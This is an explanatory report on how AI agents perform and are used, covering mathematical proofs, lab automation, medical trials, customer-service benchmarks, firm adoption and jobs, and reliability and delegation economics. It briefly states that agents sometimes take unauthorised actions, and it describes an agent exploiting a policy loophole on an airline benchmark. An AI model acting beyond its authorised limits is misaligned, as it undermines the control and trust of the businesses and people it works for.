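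In September 2026 OpenAI claimed its best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution. So the result may well be correct, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn how the solution works could be studying a different and less certain argument than the one in the Lean proof.

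A correct proof can also show less than the announcement suggests. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month while examining it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post published after the manuscript's release, objects that the published assessments mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the text. It also rejects the claim that the work solves half of the official prize problem. This is one critic's view, but Lean can't settle the dispute because it concerns what the theorem means.

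Credit is in dispute too. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on Navier–Stokes, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A Lean proof can't show where an idea came from, so it doesn't help determine what the agent contributed.

### Laboratory science

There is a similar dispute about a discovery in biology. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have added an important idea, or mostly restated what the group already knew. A record of what Claude received and what it then proposed would be needed to tell which. Without that record, the case is weak evidence that an agent can make a discovery alone.

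An experiment that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described in February 2026 separates the two roles more clearly. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. The yield depends on the mixture of salts, sugars and other ingredients, and there are far too many possible mixtures to test them all. The work went in rounds:

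1. GPT-5 proposed a set of mixtures.
2. A program rejected any design that the laboratory's robots couldn't carry out.
3. The robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each mixture made.
4. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round.

The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. The cost of the ingredients fell to $422 per gram of protein, about 40% below the previous best of $698.

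GPT-5 chose the mixtures and interpreted the data, while people chose the goal, built the automated laboratory, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and oversaw the equipment. The goal was unusually convenient because a robot can measure yield and nobody has to judge whether the result is interesting. The study covers one protein and one production method, and both companies have a commercial interest in automated research. The study also doesn't show how much the model's reasoning mattered. A stricter test would compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program given the same 36,000 reactions.

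### Medicine

#### Taking a history

The most relevant trial with real patients tested AMIE, a conversational system from Google, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text in the days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A clinician watched every conversation live and could stop it, but never needed to. The doctor at the appointment made the diagnosis and remained responsible for treatment.

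Eight weeks later, the researchers compared AMIE's suggestions with the patients' records. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75%. Graders who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

The doctors had seen AMIE's output, so it may have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers used to judge it. The study also had no comparison group and wasn't designed to show whether patients recovered sooner. A hundred conversations without an emergency stop are encouraging, but too few to reliably reveal a dangerous mistake that happens once in 1,000 conversations.

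#### Advising clinicians

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) is a much larger study of a more limited use of AI. It covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model that reads their notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

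AI Consult is closer to an adviser than an agent, since it orders nothing and the clinician can ignore it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they didn't feel better. Many complaints seen in primary care clear up on their own, so even a real reduction in errors may have little effect on that measure. OpenAI helped run the study and has an interest in a good result.

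#### Choosing tests

Evidence that an agent can work through a whole diagnosis still comes mainly from simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 published case reports into exercises. The agent starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions and orders tests, and sees only the results it requests. Every test has a price, so ordering them all is expensive.

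Microsoft's system reached the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, compared with an average of 20% for 21 practising doctors, and spent less on tests. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't consult colleagues or look anything up. The cases came from a journal series known for puzzling illnesses, and a general practitioner would normally refer such cases to a specialist. The study therefore shows that the system can choose informative tests, but not whether it would avoid needless ones for the many patients who have nothing seriously wrong. It also involved no live patients, so nobody had to take responsibility for a patient's care.

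#### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than these trials by letting an AI system make a routine medical decision itself. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health start-up, whose system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system asks the patient about their condition, checks the prescription history, and then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, and the list excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse.

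In the state-regulated pilot, doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system can issue them without prior approval. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the system, so the company and its insurer carry a responsibility that would normally fall on the prescribing doctor.

There is little public evidence on how well this works. Doctronic most often cites a 99.2% match between its system's treatment plans and those of doctors in 500 urgent-care cases, but that comparison came before the pilot and involved a different task. For renewals, the key measure is how often the system misses a reason to stop or change a drug, such as a new side effect or a pregnancy. Such cases are rare, so a system could agree with doctors almost all the time and still miss many of them.

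### Customer service

#### The tau-bench tests

A customer-service agent has to understand what a customer wants, follow company policy and change the records correctly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests all three, with shop and airline versions. A second language model plays the customer, following a written goal but revealing details only as the conversation goes on.

Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp and have the refund paid to a new card. The agent would need to confirm who the customer is, find the order and check the policy, which allows refunds only to the original card or a gift card. It should then explain this, get the customer's clear agreement to one of those options, and enter the return. A program then compares the shop's database with the correct version. The agent fails if it refunds the new card, or if it promises the right refund but never records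 it.

The test also runs each task several times. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of them. The simulated customer words the request differently each time, so a company would see much of this variation if many customers had the same problem. As with METR's software tasks, the average combines requests that the model handled dependably with others that it didn't.

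Later versions are harder. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), Barres and colleagues added telephone support tasks, in which the customer must do some of the steps. The agent can see the account, for example, but only the customer can turn off flight mode on the phone. GPT-4.1 completed 74% of shop tasks but only 34% of telephone tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 98.2% on the telephone tasks for Claude Opus 4.5. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) requires agents to find the relevant rules in about 700 bank documents, and the best models of early 2026 completed only about a quarter of its tasks.

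Disputes about individual tasks matter more when scores are high. In one airline task, a passenger with a basic ticket wanted to change flights, which the policy didn't allow. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy allowed an upgrade to a better cabin, and that passengers in that cabin could change flights, so it proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight. The test counted this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal. The passenger would have been delighted, but the airline might have wanted to close the loophole, and it's impossible to tell from the written policy which view is right.

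#### Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Salesforce, which sells business software, have published figures on using AI for their own customer service. The table lists what the companies and their chief executives have said.

| | Klarna | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations handled by AI | Two-thirds of chats (first month, early 2024) | About half (September 2025) |
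| Effect on staffing | Work equal to 700 full-time staff in 2024, and 853 by late 2025 | Support staff cut from 9,000 to about 5,000 |
| Customer satisfaction | On a par with human staff | About the same as with human staff |
| Other claims | Problems solved in under 2 minutes, down from 11 | Some staff moved to sales and other work |

The staffing figures measure different things. Klarna's 700 is an estimate of how many people it would have taken to handle the same conversations, while Salesforce's 4,000 is a fall in the number of people in support jobs. Some of the people who left those jobs moved to other roles at Salesforce.

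Equal satisfaction scores could also mean that human staff did better work than the AI system, if it answered simple questions and left them the customers who were angry or had complicated problems. A fair comparison would assign similar customers to the AI system or to a person at random. Both companies also had reasons to present the results favorably, since Klarna was preparing to sell shares and Salesforce sells the agent it uses.

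Klarna later partly changed course. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and that the company was recruiting so that customers could always speak to a person. But Klarna's estimate of the work its AI does kept rising after that, from the equivalent of 700 full-time staff to 853. The company had added people for the conversations where they matter most and left the routine ones to AI.

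### How soon errors show, and who bears them

Lean immediately rejects a proof that contains a mistake, but a mistake in an ordinary written proof can go unnoticed for years, and the mathematicians who read it or build on it bear the consequences. OpenAI's sign error spread this way from one manuscript to two others. In the Ginkgo laboratory, a bad mixture showed up as a low yield in the same round of tests, and the companies running the experiment paid for the wasted ingredients.

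Customers often notice errors themselves, such as a refund that doesn't arrive, but wrong advice takes longer to notice because they have to act on it first. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused his claim because its policy didn't allow this, and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline paid only because Moffatt pursued this small sum for more than a year, and customers who give up bear the loss themselves.

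Errors in medicine can be the slowest to appear and the hardest to trace. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, so nobody discovers it, or may get worse months later, when the illness itself could also be the cause. A doctor, clinic or insurer may be legally responsible, as Doctronic's insurer is in Utah, but compensation can't undo the harm to the patient.

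## How widely do firms use agents, and what has it changed?

About 22% of US firms used AI in some part of their business in July 2026. Agents are common mainly in large companies and in software work, and few firms say AI has made a big difference to their profits. The clearest sign of an effect on employment is that some employers are hiring fewer beginners.

### What surveys of firms measure

A headline about firms adopting AI can mean that they use AI of any kind, have tried agents, run agents at scale, or earn more as a result. The 22% figure comes from a US Census Bureau survey that asks a representative sample of firms about any use of AI, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported it in August 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, is the best recent source on agents and profit.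 In the table, large organisations are those with revenue of at least $1 billion.

| Claim | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses AI in any business function | 22% of US firms | Census Bureau, July 2026 |
| The organisation has at least experimented with agents | 73% at large organisations, 59% at smaller ones | Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 |
| The organisation is scaling agents in at least one function | 40% at large organisations, 22% at smaller ones | Same survey |
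| AI has added something to operating profit | 37% of respondents | Same survey |
| AI accounts for at least 5% of operating profit and has brought "significant" value | 6% of respondents | Same survey |

#### Any use of AI

The Census Bureau counts a firm as using AI if it did so in any business function in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a manufacturer that used AI just for marketing could answer no. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the old question that the share of firms using AI, weighted by employment, had slipped to 11%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gets 32% from the new question for November 2025 to January 2026. The two estimates are only months apart, so most of the jump must come from the wording.

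AI use has grown steadily as measured by the new question alone. The working paper found that 18% of firms used AI at the turn of the year, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports between 17% and 20% from December to early May. Firms predicted their own use well, since at the turn of the year they expected it to reach 22% within six months.

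Surveys of workers give higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% of firms with about 41% of individuals who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI at work. One reason for the gap is that a company with 100,000 staff counts as one firm. Another is that staff use chatbots at firms that haven't formally adopted AI.

In the McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents work for an organisation that regularly uses AI. The Census figures for August 2026 in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* are much lower, ranging from about a fifth of the smallest US firms to more than a third of the largest. Most US firms are very small, but size doesn't fully explain the difference, since even the largest firms are well below McKinsey's figure. People who answer a consultancy's survey about AI probably work at firms unusually interested in it, so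 McKinsey's figures for agents are likely too high for the economy as a whole, though the changes from year to year are still informative.

#### Agents

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, while the share that had at least tried them rose only from 70% to 73%. Large firms thus seem to have moved from trials to regular use. Among smaller firms, the share scaling agents stayed at about 22%. A firm counts as scaling agents even if it does so in a single department. Scaling is most common in IT, where only about 12% of all respondents reported it.

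Small businesses use agents much less than they use chatbots. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners, and 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18% of those users, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, had agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Owners who sought out a business course are probably keener on new tools than most.

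#### Profit

About the same share of respondents report a gain in operating profit from AI as a year earlier (37%), even though many more large firms now run agents at scale. The question covers all kinds of AI and counts gains of any size. Respondents also have to estimate how much of the year's profit came from AI, which few can measure.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but 89% said it had not affected their productivity between 2023 and 2025. On average, executives reported that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29%. Most of those three years came before agents were widely sold, so the survey is weak evidence of how agents affect productivity now.

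Individuals are much more positive. In the McKinsey survey, 80% say AI has made them more productive. Some of them may be mistaken, like the programmers in METR's trial who thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. But even real time savings can fail to raise a firm's profit. An analyst who finishes a report two hours early adds nothing to profit if the client pays the same fee and the analyst spends the time polishing the slides.

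Firms that use AI heavily tend to grow faster. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 68% of small businesses that used AI frequently had increased their revenue in 2025, compared with 37% of those that rarely or never used it. PYMNTS warns that this doesn't show AI caused the growth. A business with rising sales has more money for new tools and more work to use them for.

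### What agents do at work

#### Short runs with a person nearby

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems that were in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The teams chose to limit the agents this way, giving up some of what the models could do for more control.

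One of the agents prepares requests for insurers to approve a patient's treatment, which clinicians would otherwise do. A delay of several minutes matters little for such an agent, because people take far longer. Just over half of the systems serve the company's own employees, who can catch a mistake before it reaches a customer.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed industry-wide rates. Companies may let agents run longer with the stronger models of late 2026.

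Usage logs also show frequent human involvement. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people worked with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four rounds, and each prompt leads to around ten actions by the agent. People make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes about 80% of those about how to do it.

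Much longer runs are rare. Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January. The figure then fell slightly while the number of users doubled.

Anthropic studied almost a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. The data can miss reviews that happen later in the customer's systems.

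#### Requests to OpenAI's agent

OpenAI's data on Codex seems to show far longer tasks. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI research shows agents handling 8 hour tasks as Codex adoption soars* reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual users had asked for something that would take a person more than an hour, and about a quarter for something that would take more than eight hours.

These figures count users who made at least one such request, so they include someone who gave Codex 200 small jobs and one big one. They also describe what people asked for, which may differ from what Codex completed. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that the study doesn't directly demonstrate gains in productivity, software quality or business results. OpenAI measures activity by the amount of text an agent produces, which can rise because the agent is doing more or because it is struggling.

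#### How much of the work is software

Programming made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customer-built agents, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting actions somewhat overstates programming's share of agent use, because an agent that edits and tests a program takes many small actions, while one that answers a customer's question may take two or three.

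Codex is spreading beyond software development. About 20% of its five million weekly users are non-developers, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developers using Codex at client organisations grew 189-fold from August 2025, which was possible only because there were so few at the start. OpenAI's own staff use Codex for recruiting, sales and planning, but client organisations still use it mostly for engineering, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026).

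People also use coding agents for tasks that involve little programming. The share of Claude Code sessions spent on writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A count of coding-tool users therefore overstates how much of the work is software development.

AI use in general has a different pattern from agent use. Among US firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing and 41% in IT, according to the Census Bureau working paper. A firm can have a chatbot draft its advertisements without changing anything else, whereas an agent needs access to company systems and some way to check its results, both of which programmers already had.

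### What has happened to jobs

#### Young workers

The most discussed evidence of an effect on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford University (August 2026). They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement of workers.

The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If two groups each start with 100 workers, the gap is 19% when the exposed group shrinks to 81 and the other stays at 100, but also when the exposed group shrinks to 97 and the other grows to 120. Factors other than AI may also have affected the exposed occupations. Technology companies, for instance, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when borrowing became more expensive.

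Evidence from firms makes it more plausible that AI explains part of the gap. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for *Working with AI* (2026). Only two reported that employees had lost their jobs to automation, but about two-thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Ten had hired more. PYMNTS likewise found that small businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. Reduced hiring hurts people looking for a first job most, and experienced staff may not notice it.

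*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift in the same direction at Anthropic itself, where junior positions now make up a smaller share of technical hiring. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share fell from 27% to 9%. Anthropic uses its own agents more heavily than almost any other company, so this may be an early sign of what other firms will do, or it may be peculiar to an AI developer.

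#### Surveys that find little change

Most employers report that AI has not changed the size of their workforce. In *Firm Data on AI*, more than 90% of executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over three years. The Census Bureau working paper found AI-related staff reductions at only 2% of firms. Among the small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 84% reported no change, 6% had cut staff because of AI, and 5% had added some.

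McKinsey's respondents report workforce cuts more often. In 2025, 32% predicted that AI would shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. The share expecting a reduction over the following year has nevertheless risen to 39%.

These results are consistent with the Stanford finding, because surveys of total headcount don't measure the mix of junior and experienced staff. A firm that replaces three departing juniors with three experienced engineers would report no change, even though it has three fewer jobs for beginners.

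The Census Bureau working paper also found that firms using AI in more functions, and spending more on it, were more likely to report job reductions. After accounting for those factors, staff use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to reductions. This is consistent with jobs changing when a firm reorganises around AI rather than when employees draft emails with it. But the pattern doesn't establish cause, because a firm that was already cutting costs might both buy AI and reduce staff.

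#### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

*The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (CAIS, 2026) reports that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced redundancies. The cuts amount to less than 0.1% of US employment, though they may matter a great deal in particular occupations or towns.

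An employer's statement is weak evidence that AI caused a cut. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales have fallen, may prefer to attribute the cut to AI because that sounds better to investors. A company may also cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI spending caused the job losses but no agent took over the work. Some companies announce cuts based on savings they expect but have not yet made, and McKinsey's results show how unreliable such expectations have been.

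The count could also be too low. Employers who worry about bad publicity may describe AI-related cuts as a reorganisation, and a list of job cuts leaves out vacancies that employers never advertise. The total also does not subtract new jobs or people who move to other roles, as some of Salesforce's support staff did. Researchers can learn more about whether AI causes job losses by comparing similar firms or occupations before and after some of them adopt it.

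### Why use lags behind ability

Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest Claude Code runs grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out. If the models' ability had been the limit, each release should have brought a sudden increase. The steady rise fits better with growing trust and product improvements.

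The design of a tool seems to affect how much people delegate to it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) finds that people delegate more decisions in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products, even when both use the same model. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in the chat and office products but a single human prompt in Claude Code, though the users of these products may also differ.

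#### Cost per finished task

The price of running an agent is only part of what a finished task costs. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, at a cost of $60. The agent's attempt costs $5 and checking it takes 15 minutes, or $15. If the employee does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, the expected cost is:

$5 + $15 + $60 × (1 − success rate)

At a 50% success rate, the average task costs $50 with the agent, $10 less than without it. At 80%, it costs $32. Below 33%, the agent costs more than it saves. Halving the price of the model would save $2.50 per task, while halving the checking time would save $7.50. Cheaper models alone may therefore save little on work that people have to check closely.

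Cost seems to hold back heavy users of AI more than firms that have barely begun. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents say operating costs have limited their organisation's use of AI. The firms that report the largest gains from AI are about three times as likely as others to say cost has limited their use of coding agents. Among small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who use AI, 73% pay nothing or less than $100 a month.

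#### Data and old systems

Kiplinger lists data problems, security, trust and old IT systems among the main obstacles to adoption. The old systems keep records in separate places, and an agent can't combine them. This is plausible, since an invoice agent that can't open the bank statements would send reminders for invoices already paid. But much of the support for these claims comes from consultants and software companies that sell the remedy, and there is little data on how much adoption each problem prevents.

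The interviews by Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence of one integration problem. Teams build an agent's instructions and tests around a particular model, so even a more capable new model can break a working system. Some teams keep old models running alongside new ones for this reason. The agents that firms already use can therefore take a while to benefit from models with better test scores.

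Small-business workers name more basic obstacles. In a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey, 47% mentioned privacy or security and 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. Only 6% of those who used AI had automated a process with minimal human involvement.

#### Reorganising the work

Nearly three-quarters of the firms with the largest gains in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. Redesign plausibly helps, because if an agent drafts contracts in minutes but a partner still reviews them once a week, clients wait almost as long as before.

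However, the evidence for this is only a correlation, and the high-gain group has 92 respondents. Well-run firms may be better at both redesigning work and making money. McKinsey also advises companies on such changes, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

#### People's attention

Some of the most direct evidence concerns how much time people have to supervise agents, though it comes mainly from Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with the company's staff logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. But Business Today reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include that waiting, agents worked for only about 1.2 of them.

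Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In response, staff have built tools to keep track of the agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

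## What keeps agents from being left to work alone?

An agent can be worth using long before anyone should leave it unsupervised. If an employee checks its work, it only has to succeed often enough to justify the effort of checking, but if it works alone, its failures must be very rare or have very minor consequences. Agents seldom meet that second standard on long tasks. They also sometimes take unauthorised actions. For some kinds of work, the law requires a person to make or approve the decision.

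### How errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds in 0.99^100, or 37%, of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 90%.

The agent can make the same gain by fixing its mistakes before they do damage. If it fixes half of them, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and 61% of attempts succeed. If it fixes nine in ten, 90% succeed. The invoice agent described earlier got an error message when a reminder bounced, so it looked for a newer address. A reminder sent to a customer who has already paid produces no error message, and the agent couldn't take it back even if it noticed the mistake.

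#### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how agents fail on METR's software tasks. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the work would take a person. If t is the human time and T is the agent's 50% time horizon, then:

success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ T)

T, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also puts the 80% horizon at ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Ord took the model's good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

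The model predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 0.32 of its 50% horizon of 16 hours. The measured 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, a ratio of 0.19, so the agent was less dependable on shorter tasks than predicted. The exact ratio is uncertain, but it would still be below 0.32 with Naam's figure of four hours for the 80% horizon (0.25), or if the 50% horizon, for which METR gave only a lower bound, were 24 hours (0.13).

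Ord has since dropped the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, k:

success rate = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found k values of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. When k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, so Mythos Preview's ratio of 0.19 lies between the predictions of this model and Ord's. Because k is lower for people, a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

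The choice of curve relating success rate to task length matters most for work that must almost never fail. Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. From these figures, Ord's original model gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, METR's logistic curve gives four minutes, and Hamilton's type of curve gives two. Ord now calls such figures "deeply uncertain".

#### Do agents settle into a task?

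If agents became less likely to fail the longer they worked on a task, a supervisor could watch the start closely and then leave. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that METR's curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of eight hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour, and the failure rate stays constant within each task. The agent then succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would predict 50% success on two-hour tasks (0.71 × 0.71), but the average is 55%. The failure rate seems to fall only because the easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes. In that case, the supervisor should choose carefully which tasks to delegate, since watching the start of each one would be no special help.

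Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. For the five leading models in METR's older data, they are evidence against a failure rate that falls during a task. But this finding relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Running the same task at several lengths would be a better test.

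### Consistency and average success

Two agents with the same average score can need very different amounts of supervision. Suppose each attempts 100 tasks five times:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Always succeeds on 80 tasks, always fails on 20 | Succeeds in four of five runs on every task |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 80 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

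A company could give Agent A the 80 tasks it can do and keep the rest for people, but it would have to check everything Agent B did. The measure in the last row comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). For a task with success rate p, it equals (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

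Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and changed details such as date formats.

Average success rose a great deal over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains in reliability were moderate in customer service and close to zero on the assistant tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models try more ways of solving a problem. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request, which is a problem for any company whose customers write their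 own requests.

These results seem to conflict with METR's data, in which models either passed or failed every run in 83% of cases. The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference. METR's tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, and an agent's results at either extreme will be consistent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that even on METR's tasks, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding once. If the length for a single success is 16 hours, the length for four in a row is roughly seven.

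An inconsistent agent would need less checking if it could flag the work it had probably gotten wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help anyone decide which work to check. The reports are useful for this only if confidence is higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails. Recent models have generally improved at this in customer service, but not noticeably on the assistant tasks, where some have become worse.

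The study used one harness for each set of tasks and included none of the leading models of late 2026. It is good evidence that agents with higher average scores aren't automatically more consistent, but it can't show how consistent today's best agents are.

### When delegation pays

The previous section calculated the cost of delegating a $60 task. In general, if a person must redo failed work from scratch, delegation saves money when:

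success rate > (agent's cost + checking cost) ÷ cost of doing the task by hand

For a task that costs $400 by hand and $20 with an agent, the agent must succeed more than 30% of the time to save money if checking the result costs $100, and more than 80% of the time if checking costs $300.

Some kinds of work take much longer to check than others. An accountant can compare a total with a bank statement in a minute, but a lawyer who checks a memo may have to read most of the cases it relies on. The GDPval comparisons run by Patwardhan and colleagues took at least a seventh as long as the work, which would be $57 of checking on a $400 task. But the experts only had to say which piece was better, and someone responsible for a memo would need to check it more thoroughly.

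Patwardhan and colleagues also consider letting the agent try again before a person takes over. If checking costs $100, a second attempt adds $120, so it saves money only if the agent has more than a 30% chance of succeeding after a first failure. Agent A in the table would always fail again, while Agent B would usually succeed.

Failed work can also be worth keeping. If a person can repair it for $200 instead of redoing it for $400, the success rate the agent needs to break even drops from 80% to 60% when checking costs $300. If checking costs $100, the agent would save money even if every attempt needed repair, because the total would be $320.

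#### Errors that checking misses

So far the calculation assumes that the person finds every error. If checking misses some, the expected cost of delegation is:

agent + checking + (1 − success rate) × (share of failures caught × cost by hand + share missed × cost of a missed error)

The table gives the success rate above which delegation pays for the same $400 task.

| | $100 of checking | $300 of checking |
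|---|---|---|
| Checking finds every failure | 30% | 80% |
| It misses one in ten, at $5,000 each | 67% | 91% |
| It misses one in ten, at $20,000 each | 88% | 97% |

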